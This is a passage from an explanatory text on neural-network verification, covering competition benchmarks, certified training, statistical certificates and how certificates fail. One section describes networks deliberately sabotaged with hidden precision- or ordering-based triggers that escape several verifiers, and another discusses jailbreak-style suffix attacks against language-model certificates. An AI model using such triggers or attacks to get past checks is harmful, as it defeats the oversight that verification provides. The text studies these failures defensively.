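The vision transformers are the smallest image classifiers in the table and the least often settled. In attention, a transformer multiplies some values by weights that themselves depend on the input. Bound propagation has to relax these products as well as the exponential functions that produce the weights, and the errors accumulate. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already simplified the networks. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and divide an image into 4 or 16 patches. The team also replaced layer normalisation,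 which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

A larger input does not always make a question harder either. α,β-CROWN settled more questions on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although TinyImageNet images have three times as many values.

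Region size matters a great deal in another benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. Its 45 questions cover three images for each of three networks, at five L-infinity distances from 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 and proved robustness for none. This leaves at most two questions open, so at least seven of the nine at the smallest distance have a counterexample. Two of the three networks label more than 95% of German traffic signs correctly.

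### What the totals count

In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions across 16 benchmarks, or about 95%. It proved 1,493 specifications and refuted 1,082.

This figure counts refutations as well as proofs, and 42% of the settled questions were refutations, so it is not the share of networks or decisions that are safe. The total also depends heavily on the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have 4,000 parameters and which supplied 1,080 of the 2,575 answers. The competition's ranking avoids this by giving each benchmark equal weight. Of the 124 questions that α,β-CROWN left open, 123 came from three image-classification benchmarks.

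The people who propose a benchmark also choose its problems, and they often remove the easy ones. For the vision transformers, they kept only images for which a strong attack found no counterexample and basic bound propagation could not easily prove robustness.

Suppose such a filter starts with 1,000 images. The attack breaks 400, basic bounds prove another 400 robust, and the remaining 200 go into the benchmark. If a tool proves 125 of those, its score is 62.5%. Across the original 1,000 images, however, the three methods together have settled 92.5%, and the basic bounds and the tool have proved 52.5% robust. Neither percentage can be calculated from the tool's score alone.

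For CIFAR-100, the proposers instead removed images that basic bounds could prove but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to check for unsound tools. Other benchmarks have no such filter. ACAS Xu uses the original properties, and safeNLP draws its questions at random from a larger set. Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a low one may only reflect strict filtering.

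The effect can be measured directly with a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen added in 2026. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. He then selected 60 of those questions, choosing 18 that the tool had failed to settle and 18 that had taken it between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The tool settled 63% of this selection with an average limit of six minutes.

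### The state of the art in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again in the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the regular track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. It settled more questions than in 2025 mostly because the track had more of them. The regular track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks, and the vision transformers and VGG-16 moved into it from a separate track. The share settled fell slightly, to 94%.

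On CIFAR-100, the tool's share rose from 64.5% to 80% in one year, though some of that gain may be luck in the choice of images. The share for NeuralSAT, another tool in the competition, rose from 56% to 68.5% on the same benchmark, although the reports for both years list the same version of its code. Unless the listed version is out of date, the 2026 questions were probably easier.

The 2026 competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient-based attack and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. On CIFAR-100, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust and SuperSimple proved none. Branch and bound therefore adds few counterexamples on these benchmarks but many proofs,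 especially where a filter has already removed the easy ones.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor, so these methods now seem fairly easy to reproduce.

### Regions with a physical meaning

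Several competition benchmarks use regions that correspond to something in the real world, instead of small changes to every pixel, which are convenient to verify but concern few engineers.

One comes from a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Verifying it over raw pixels would raise the usual problem that nobody can write down which images are realistic. The researchers instead place a generator in front of the controller. The generator takes four numbers and draws the image that the camera would see:

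- the aircraft's distance from the centre line
- the angle between its heading and the centre line
- two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for variation in the surroundings

The generator and controller together form one network with 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The specification requires the steering output to stay close to a linear formula, which other tools can use to analyse the aircraft's motion. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one refutation. The proofs cover ranges of positions and headings, which is much closer to what an engineer wants than a guarantee about pixel noise, but they apply only to images the generator can produce.

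The aerospace company Collins contributed another case. Its three networks use 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over time to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some specifications require the estimate to remain stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require monotonicity, meaning that shifting the readings in one direction should never move the estimate the wrong way. The networks have at most 262,000 parameters, and six tools settled all 62 specifications, proving 39 and refuting 23. The refutations may be more useful to a manufacturer than the proofs, because each comes with a set of readings that engineers can examine.

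Realistic regions can also be very small. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movement instead of pixel noise, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions in 2025, 94 of them with proofs. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Vibration alone moves a robot's camera further than that. Even these movements change many pixels at once. The specification gives each pixel its own range, which allows combinations of pixel values that no single camera position would produce and makes the property harder to prove than necessary.

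Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe optimal robust explanations, which identify a smallest or lowest-penalty set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision while the others change. Such a certificate can cover very large changes to some inputs, because it does not limit how far all of them may move together. In the small two-input network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, fixing x1 alone is enough, because with x1 = 1 the network outputs class 1 for every x2 in the square. Fixing x2 alone is not enough, because lowering x1 to −0.5 produces a tie. The search is difficult because each candidate set needs a separate verification run, and 20 inputs already have about a million subsets.

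### Training networks to be certifiable

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct label for each training image. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss anywhere in a region around the image. That worst loss is as hard to compute as the verification problem itself, so researchers replace it with something cheaper:

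- Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point an attack can find. This is never higher than the true worst loss, and it may miss failures.
- Interval training computes bounds on every output by interval arithmetic and uses the loss for the worst combination. This is never lower than the true worst loss.

Suppose both inputs of the small network can move by up to 0.1 from x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5. Intervals give z1 between 1.3 and 1.7 and z2 between 0.3 and 0.7, so y1 is at least 2.2 and y2 is at most −4.4. This guarantees a margin of at least 6.6, while the true worst margin is 7.2. The interval version trains on this bound, and can improve it either by making the decision more robust or by changing the weights so that the intervals become tighter. The tighter intervals are why such networks are easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues found far fewer unstable neurons after certified training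 than after adversarial training in a network of the same design.

Interval bounds are very loose at the start of training and in deep networks, so a network that minimises only the interval loss gives up a lot of accuracy. Current methods compromise. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the slopes in bound propagation). A small α keeps the network accurate, and a larger α makes proofs easier.

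Kaulen trained the six networks in his 2026 benchmark this way. The table shows results for 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and that α,β-CROWN proves robust at the stated L-infinity distance.

| Images and distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled in 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
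| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider version | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider version | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a verifier can usually prove few or none of those decisions robust at such distances. Wicker and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Bayesian traffic-sign network.

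Ordinary accuracy falls steeply as the certified distance grows. At two grey levels, a developer gives up perhaps ten percentage points of accuracy to get proofs for two thirds of the images. At eight grey levels, a change still barely visible to a person, the network mislabels more than 40% of unaltered images, which rules it out for almost any safety-critical use.

The wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is more accurate than the narrower one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Either network could still be the more robust one, because some images remain unsettled. An image that the network mislabels is immediately refuted, so the network labels every unsettled image correctly, and its decision may be robust. The true share of correct and robust decisions therefore lies between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network, and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one. A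 developer who needs certificates today would choose the narrower network, because unproven robustness is of no use for certification.

Verification takes substantial computation even for these modest networks. The 2,994 questions that timed out used about 35 days of computing in total. Kaulen concludes that complete verification has become a major bottleneck for certified training. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend reserving certification for safety-critical or security-critical settings because it takes so much computation, and using less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere.

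### Sentence classifiers and language models

Text poses a different problem from images, because a person changes a sentence in whole characters or words. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be left alone or replaced by one of four synonyms, there are about 95 trillion versions. The safeNLP benchmark gets around this by verifying a small classifier that sits behind a language model:

1. Take a sentence that the system must recognise, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine.
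2. Produce variants with altered characters and words, and have a language model called Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
3. Turn every variant into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all the vectors.
5. Check that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

The benchmark has two classifiers, one for questions about the chatbot's identity and one for medical queries. Both matter because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and bad medical advice can hurt people. Each classifier is small, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which explains why α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 verification problems within 20 seconds each.

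It proved 433 of the boxes safe and found a misclassified point in each of the other 647. Such a point might not correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and the variants occupy only a few places inside it, so most of the box is far from any sentence the researchers generated. Finding a misclassified point is therefore weak evidence that a user could fool the classifier.

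A proof, by contrast, covers every sentence whose vector falls in the box, including ones that nobody has written yet. But a new way of asking the same question may produce a vector outside the box, which the proof does not cover. The proof also takes Sentence-BERT as given, so it does not show that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors.

Verifying the language model itself would be far harder. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters and process at most 16 patches, and tools still leave many questions about them unanswered. Large language models have billions of parameters and dozens of layers, and they read thousands of words or word fragments at a time. They also generate text piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover every partial answer the model might write. In 2026, NeuralSAT's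 developers published work towards verifying large GPT models, the family of transformers behind ChatGPT.

For a small, finite set of prompts, a simple alternative is to run them all. Suppose a prompt template has three blanks with 100 options each, which gives a million possible prompts, and the system always chooses the most probable next word, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. At one second per prompt, running them all takes about 12 days on one machine, and the result is exact for those prompts however large the model is. Adding three more blanks of the same kind would multiply the time by a million.

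Statistical certificates scale much better. A tester draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, runs the model on each, and has a person or a program judge whether the answer is acceptable. The binomial bound applies as it does to any other network, so 4,603 prompts without a failure again put the failure rate under that distribution below 0.1% with 99% confidence. If the model's answers are also random, the rate is the probability that a random answer to a random prompt fails. If the judge overlooks one failure in five, the same test supports only a bound of 0.125%.

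What such a certificate guarantees depends mostly on the prompt distribution. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely among real users as it was in the test, the failure rate for users is at most ten times the certified rate, or 1% in this example. If the test distribution left out some common kind of request, the certificate gives no bound for it.

An attacker is the extreme case, because an attacker picks the prompt. Suppose a certificate shows that a model complies less than 0.1% of the time when a harmful request is followed by 20 random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 such endings. Up to about 10^91 of them could still make the model comply, and an attacker with a good search method needs to find only one. The certificate is still correct, and it may be useful for estimating how often ordinary users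 will see a failure. Even for ordinary use, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could produce nearly 10,000 failures daily and stay within the certified rate.

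## The assumptions behind a certificate and how certificates fail

Every certificate depends on assumptions that its proof does not check. The deployed network must compute the same function as the mathematical model, the verifier's code must be correct, and any constants used in the proof must be valid. Even then, the specification may describe the wrong hazard, and a certified failure rate applies only while the inputs keep coming from the same source.

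### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually prove a property of a function over the real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. On a calculator with three significant digits, 1000 + 1 − 1000 gives 0, because 1001 rounds to 1000, while 1000 − 1000 + 1 gives 1. The standard 32-bit format has about seven digits, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

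According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these discrepancies build up in operations such as convolutions and are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers handle their own rounding carefully, but only to achieve theoretical soundness. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound either, because the deployed network still rounds.

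To test this, they sabotaged an MNIST classifier by adding a small component that responds to the precision of the arithmetic or to the order in which the computer adds numbers. The network works normally in some environments and mislabels almost every image in others. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

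Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the sabotaged networks. All ten detected the easiest order-based trigger, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest order-based trigger or the one based on precision. The hardest order-based trigger did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it matters less in practice than missing the precision trigger.

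They also describe two earlier constructions from 2021. One, by Jia and Rinard, works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The other, by Zombori and colleagues, exploits numerical errors inside the verifier's mixed-integer solver. It fooled three of the eight configurations that could run it, and none of the three relied on bound propagation alone.

All of these networks were deliberately sabotaged. They are a serious problem for anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but we can't infer from them how often rounding breaks a certificate for an honestly trained network. Rounding is most likely to break a certificate when the certified margin is very small.

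The best repair is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output if the verifier follows the same precision, rounding and order of operations. But ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough of these details. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes studies that specify the details in C code and verify the network as software.

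On parallel hardware, the order of operations can vary from run to run. The verifier would then have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. A looser alternative is to use a textbook error bound that holds for any order. The rounding error in a 32-bit sum of n numbers is at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this bound is about 0.06. A verifier could add such a bound at every layer and require a margin larger than the total, but the bounds accumulate and would make many true properties unprovable. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

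### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. They published two sets of scores. With zero tolerance, a counterexample counts only if it violates the specification when the organisers rerun it. The other scoring allows a tolerance of 0.000001 in this check, so it accepts more counterexamples. The table gives the results for the regular track. "Incorrect" includes both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

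| Tool | Proofs credited, zero tolerance | Proofs credited, small tolerance | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

For every tool, the number of proofs lost under the second scoring equals the increase in incorrect results, because a claimed proof counts as incorrect when a borderline counterexample overturns it.

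With zero tolerance, two contradictory answers could both earn points. On the 1,080 safeNLP questions, α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 refutations and SobolBox for 795 proofs, so both answers earned points on at least 362 questions. The competition's version of *SoundnessBench* had 50 specifications, all false by design. α,β-CROWN received credit for refuting all 50, while NeuralSAT received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. Presumably the competition gave points to a tool that found a borderline counterexample but did not count the counterexample against tools that claimed a proof.

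A tolerance can cause the opposite error and make a true property look false. In the small two-input network, y1 is at most 6 on the square. If the tolerance allows counterexamples slightly outside the square, x1 = 1.000001 and x2 = −1 gives y1 = 6.000004, which appears to refute this bound.

Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule for 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the stated region. If the output violates the specification only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. They concede that verdicts very close to a boundary still depend on rounding in the software that checks them. Users can avoid most of this problem by specifying a margin, such as requiring the correct class to lead by at least 0.001.

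### Errors in the verifier's code

A verifier's errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every specification in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* includes specifications with planted failures, so any reported proof of one of them is known to be false. When Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these specifications, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not. On one network with nine planted failures, α,β-CROWN reported false proofs for all nine specifications when it split on neurons and for six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT reported nine and three, respectively.

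Both tools had the same bug because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. The network contained an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small window of values with its average. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence that their results are correct if the tools share code.

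Marabou's 2023 version also falsely reported 19 of 20 specifications on two vision transformers as proved. Its developers suspect the connection to a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

A test can only expose bugs in the features it covers. None of the verifiers claimed a false proof on the ordinary fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without average pooling. The competition's version of *SoundnessBench* uses only such standard layers, so it could not have caught the average-pooling bug. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed that version, which makes the tool's perfect score on it less impressive.

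Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests for both false proofs and false violations. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas with known answers, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unanswered but made no errors. SobolBox received 33 penalties and no credit for any proof. Most of the penalties were probably for claiming violations without a valid counterexample, because a tool that reported "proved" too readily would have earned credit on some of the unsatisfiable formulas.

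A verifier can also misread the specification. Ladner and colleagues report that the original format for specification files had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly. A tool could therefore give a valid proof of a different property from the one the user intended. The format's second version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers in several programming languages.

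Some tools now include safeguards against bugs. ACT, which entered the competition in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it computed. This can reveal a bug but cannot rule one out. Checkable proofs would be a stronger safeguard, and Kaulen and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Sampled verdicts scored as proofs

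SobolBox never proves anything, although it received credit for the third-highest number of proofs under zero tolerance. It runs the network on well-spread sample points, then uses local optimisation to search for the most extreme outputs. If the range it finds meets the specification, it reports "proved". The true range can be wider, and the developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

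Like other guided searches, SobolBox can miss a failure if no slope leads to it. In 2026, it gained a separate mode for problems with yes-or-no inputs, and that mode never reports "proved".

NNV is a conventional verifier that also offers an option based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Its results suggest that it used this option on CIFAR-100. Under zero tolerance, it received credit for 190 proofs out of 200 on that benchmark, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN, yet it proved only 71 of the 139 true specifications on the much easier ACAS Xu benchmark. Under the small tolerance, 19 of the 190 proofs counted as errors, and NNV's score on CIFAR-100 fell from 100 to 0.

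Those 19 verdicts may have been correct as statistical statements, because a random input from the region could be almost certain to keep its label even though a counterexample exists. But the competition required the property to hold for every input, and it had only one label for a positive answer, so a sampled verdict and a proof each earned ten points. Separate labels would solve this. Until they are introduced, anyone who relies on a "proved" verdict needs to know which method produced it.

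### Constants estimated from samples

DeepGO's faster mode estimates its Lipschitz constant from the points it has already evaluated, which can produce a false certificate. A small example shows how badly such an estimate can fail. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and the output

1000 ReLU(x − 0.502) − 2000 ReLU(x − 0.503) + 1000 ReLU(x − 0.504)

The output is 0 everywhere except between 0.502 and 0.504, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If a search evaluates 101 evenly spaced points, every output is 0 and so is the estimated slope. Multiplying that estimate by a safety factor still gives 0, so the search would certify a maximum of 0 when the true maximum is 1. Even 1,000 random points would miss the spike about 14% of the time.

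Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a constant of 4,000 for this network. The true value is 1,000, so the search uses four times as many points as it needs, but its certificate is still valid. Bound propagation can often tighten the constant for a small region by showing which neurons are stable there. The program must also round the constant upwards. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point execution for certificates of this type. Bayesian neural networks have a similar weakness, because a proof about an approximate posterior can give a misleading probability of safety if the approximation is poor.

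### Specifications that miss the real hazard

Distance-based regions exclude many ordinary changes. Suppose dimmer light lowers every colour value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person would hardly notice the change, but its L2 length is about 19, while published smoothing results certify radii of up to 3. Its L-infinity length is about 13 grey levels, and certified training usually aims for 8 or fewer.

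A better specification describes the change itself. If b is the amount of darkening, between 0 and 0.2, the darkened image is (1 − b) times the original. This is linear in b, so adding one layer in front of the classifier produces a network whose only input is b, which is much easier to verify. The certificate then covers fairly strong darkening, but only if it is uniform. A shadow across half of a traffic sign would need its own specification.

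Similarly, a certificate that covers every colouring of a 3 by 3 pixel sticker applies to only one of the 900 positions the sticker could take on a 32 by 32 pixel image.

Some changes to an input have no simple formula, so researchers train a generator to produce them. In one competition benchmark, a generator slants handwritten digits before a classifier labels them. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the benchmark's 72 specifications and refuted the other seven. The verifier cannot check whether the generator's images resemble real slanted handwriting, so that has to be tested by experiment.

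In another benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. Nine specifications hold and 12 fail. The nine proofs establish only that the two networks agree. Because the networks were trained together, both could associate the same image with the same wrong distance.

A specification can also be too weak. The benchmark for object detection requires at least one bounding box, the rectangle that marks an object's position, to identify the right object with enough confidence. A network can therefore pass even if it also reports objects that aren't there.

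The label in the postcondition may be wrong as well. If someone has labelled a photograph incorrectly and the network has learned the same mistake, a robustness certificate guarantees that the network makes that mistake throughout the region. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that people sometimes disagree about a label, which sets a lower limit on any classifier's error rate.

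Regions can also be too large for a single label. At an L-infinity distance of 0.5, the region around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture. No network that labels a three and a seven differently can be robust at that distance around both, so failing to certify robustness there does not indicate a fault in the network.

Checking for this kind of error requires people who know the application. They can look at examples from the edge of the region and judge whether the required output is right for each one.

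### When the inputs change

Safety engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues define the failure probability as

Σ O(x) × [N(x) ≠ f(x)]

where O(x) is the probability of input x, N(x) is the network's decision, f(x) is the correct one, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same measure, the probability of failure on demand.

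Suppose a test shows that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail. If 2% of later inputs come from a situation the test left out, such as snow, the failure rate could rise to about 2.1%. An attacker who repeats one failing input can raise it to 100%.

A deterministic certificate does not depend on the profile, because the proof holds however often inputs from the certified region occur. An attacker who stays within the region cannot make the network violate the certified property, and a change in conditions matters only if it moves inputs outside the region. When a network has only a few input variables, a simple program can check at run time whether each input lies in the certified region and switch to a fallback if it does not.

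For images, engineers have to rely on statistical monitoring, which reacts more slowly. Bensalem and colleagues recommend estimating reliability from data recorded in operation. Showing again with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 recent inputs and finding no failures. Meanwhile, the network may be making dangerous mistakes in the new conditions.

Developers also retrain the network, which changes its weights, so the old certificate no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues note that continuous improvement is normal in machine learning. Verification time therefore matters even to a manufacturer that doesn't need certificates during operation.

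### From local certificates to a reliability claim

Safety standards concern a whole system, such as a vehicle, while most certificates concern one network near one input. For a network with few inputs, one can divide the input space into regions and bound the failure probability by

Σ (probability of region) × (upper bound on the failure rate in that region)

If a region has a deterministic certificate, the upper bound on its failure rate is zero, provided the specification captures what counts as a failure, so only the other regions need testing. If certified regions contain 90% of the operational profile and 6,905 random tests in the other regions produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below 0.01% with 99.9% confidence. Testing alone would require about ten times as many tests. The 90% is usually estimated from data, so the calculation should include the uncertainty in that estimate.

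This does not work for photographs, because a new photograph will almost never lie within two grey levels of a test image, so the certified regions cover practically none of the profile. The certificates can still be used as a statistical sample to bound the failure rate. If a verifier certifies correct decisions for 660 of 1,000 random test images, then with 99.9% confidence the network is correct and certifiably robust on at least about 61% of future images from the same source, so its failure rate is at most about 39%. This bound is very loose, because the network will also be right on many images the verifier cannot certify.

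The requirement becomes stricter the longer a system runs. A camera system that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour. With a failure probability of 0.01% per decision, it would fail 3.6 times an hour on average. If failures were independent, a 99.9% chance of an hour without one would require a failure probability below about 3 in 100 million per decision. Demonstrating this would take roughly 250 million tests without a failure.

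A single wrong decision may not cause an accident, because a vehicle might act on a traffic light only after five consecutive frames agree. If each frame failed independently with probability 1%, the chance of five failures in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. But consecutive frames look almost the same, and glare that causes one failure will probably cause the next four. A certificate for the classifier does not measure this correlation, so engineers have to test the whole system.

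Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose a two-step method. Engineers first analyse and test the complete system, including in a realistic simulation, and then examine the learned components in detail. Formal methods would extend statistical guarantees from individual inputs and networks to the whole system. The researchers argue that existing methods cannot provide this kind of guarantee. They also doubt that the argument sometimes made for conventional software, that a program might have no faults, could apply to neural networks, because their failures are too easy to find.

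Aviation is a practical example. In April 2023, Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the authorities must approve a safety-critical product before it flies, and that an applicant has to show that a network has no unintended behaviour.

The Collins benchmark on component life includes specifications for robustness and monotonicity around individual test points. It also includes if-then specifications that cover wider conditions, requiring the predicted life to lie in a given range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. The if-then specifications are more useful in a safety argument because an engineer can match the sensor ranges to a phase of flight or a level of wear.

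A certificate of this kind would still be only one step in the argument. The danger comes from predictions that are too high, because a component could then fail before anyone inspects it. Beyond what a verifier proves, a full safety case would have to show that the sensors are accurate, that the stated ranges cover actual flights, and that the maintenance schedule leaves enough time to catch an error.

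### Do certificates address the right failures?

Even if every proof is correct, a certificate may guarantee the wrong thing. A typical image certificate covers faint changes to individual pixels, but not the fog, worn paint and unfamiliar signs found on roads. A manufacturer might prevent more accidents by spending its verification budget on better data and cameras.

The usual reply is that a certificate removes one class of failure completely, which testing cannot do. For example, if software is proven never to read outside its own memory, nobody needs to test for that fault and attackers cannot exploit it. Programmers value such a proof even though the software may still give wrong answers.

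The reply is convincing for controllers with few inputs. The ACAS Xu specifications cover whole classes of aircraft encounters and describe hazards that pilots would recognise. The reply is much weaker for image classifiers, because a network trained to be certifiable mislabels more unaltered images. If bad weather is a greater threat than an attacker, such a network is less accurate on ordinary images in exchange for protection against changes that rarely happen. The trade makes more sense when an attacker can alter the digital image directly.

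The objection mostly does not apply to refutations. If engineers agree that a specification is necessary, a counterexample to it is a fault they need to fix, even if the specification leaves out other requirements.
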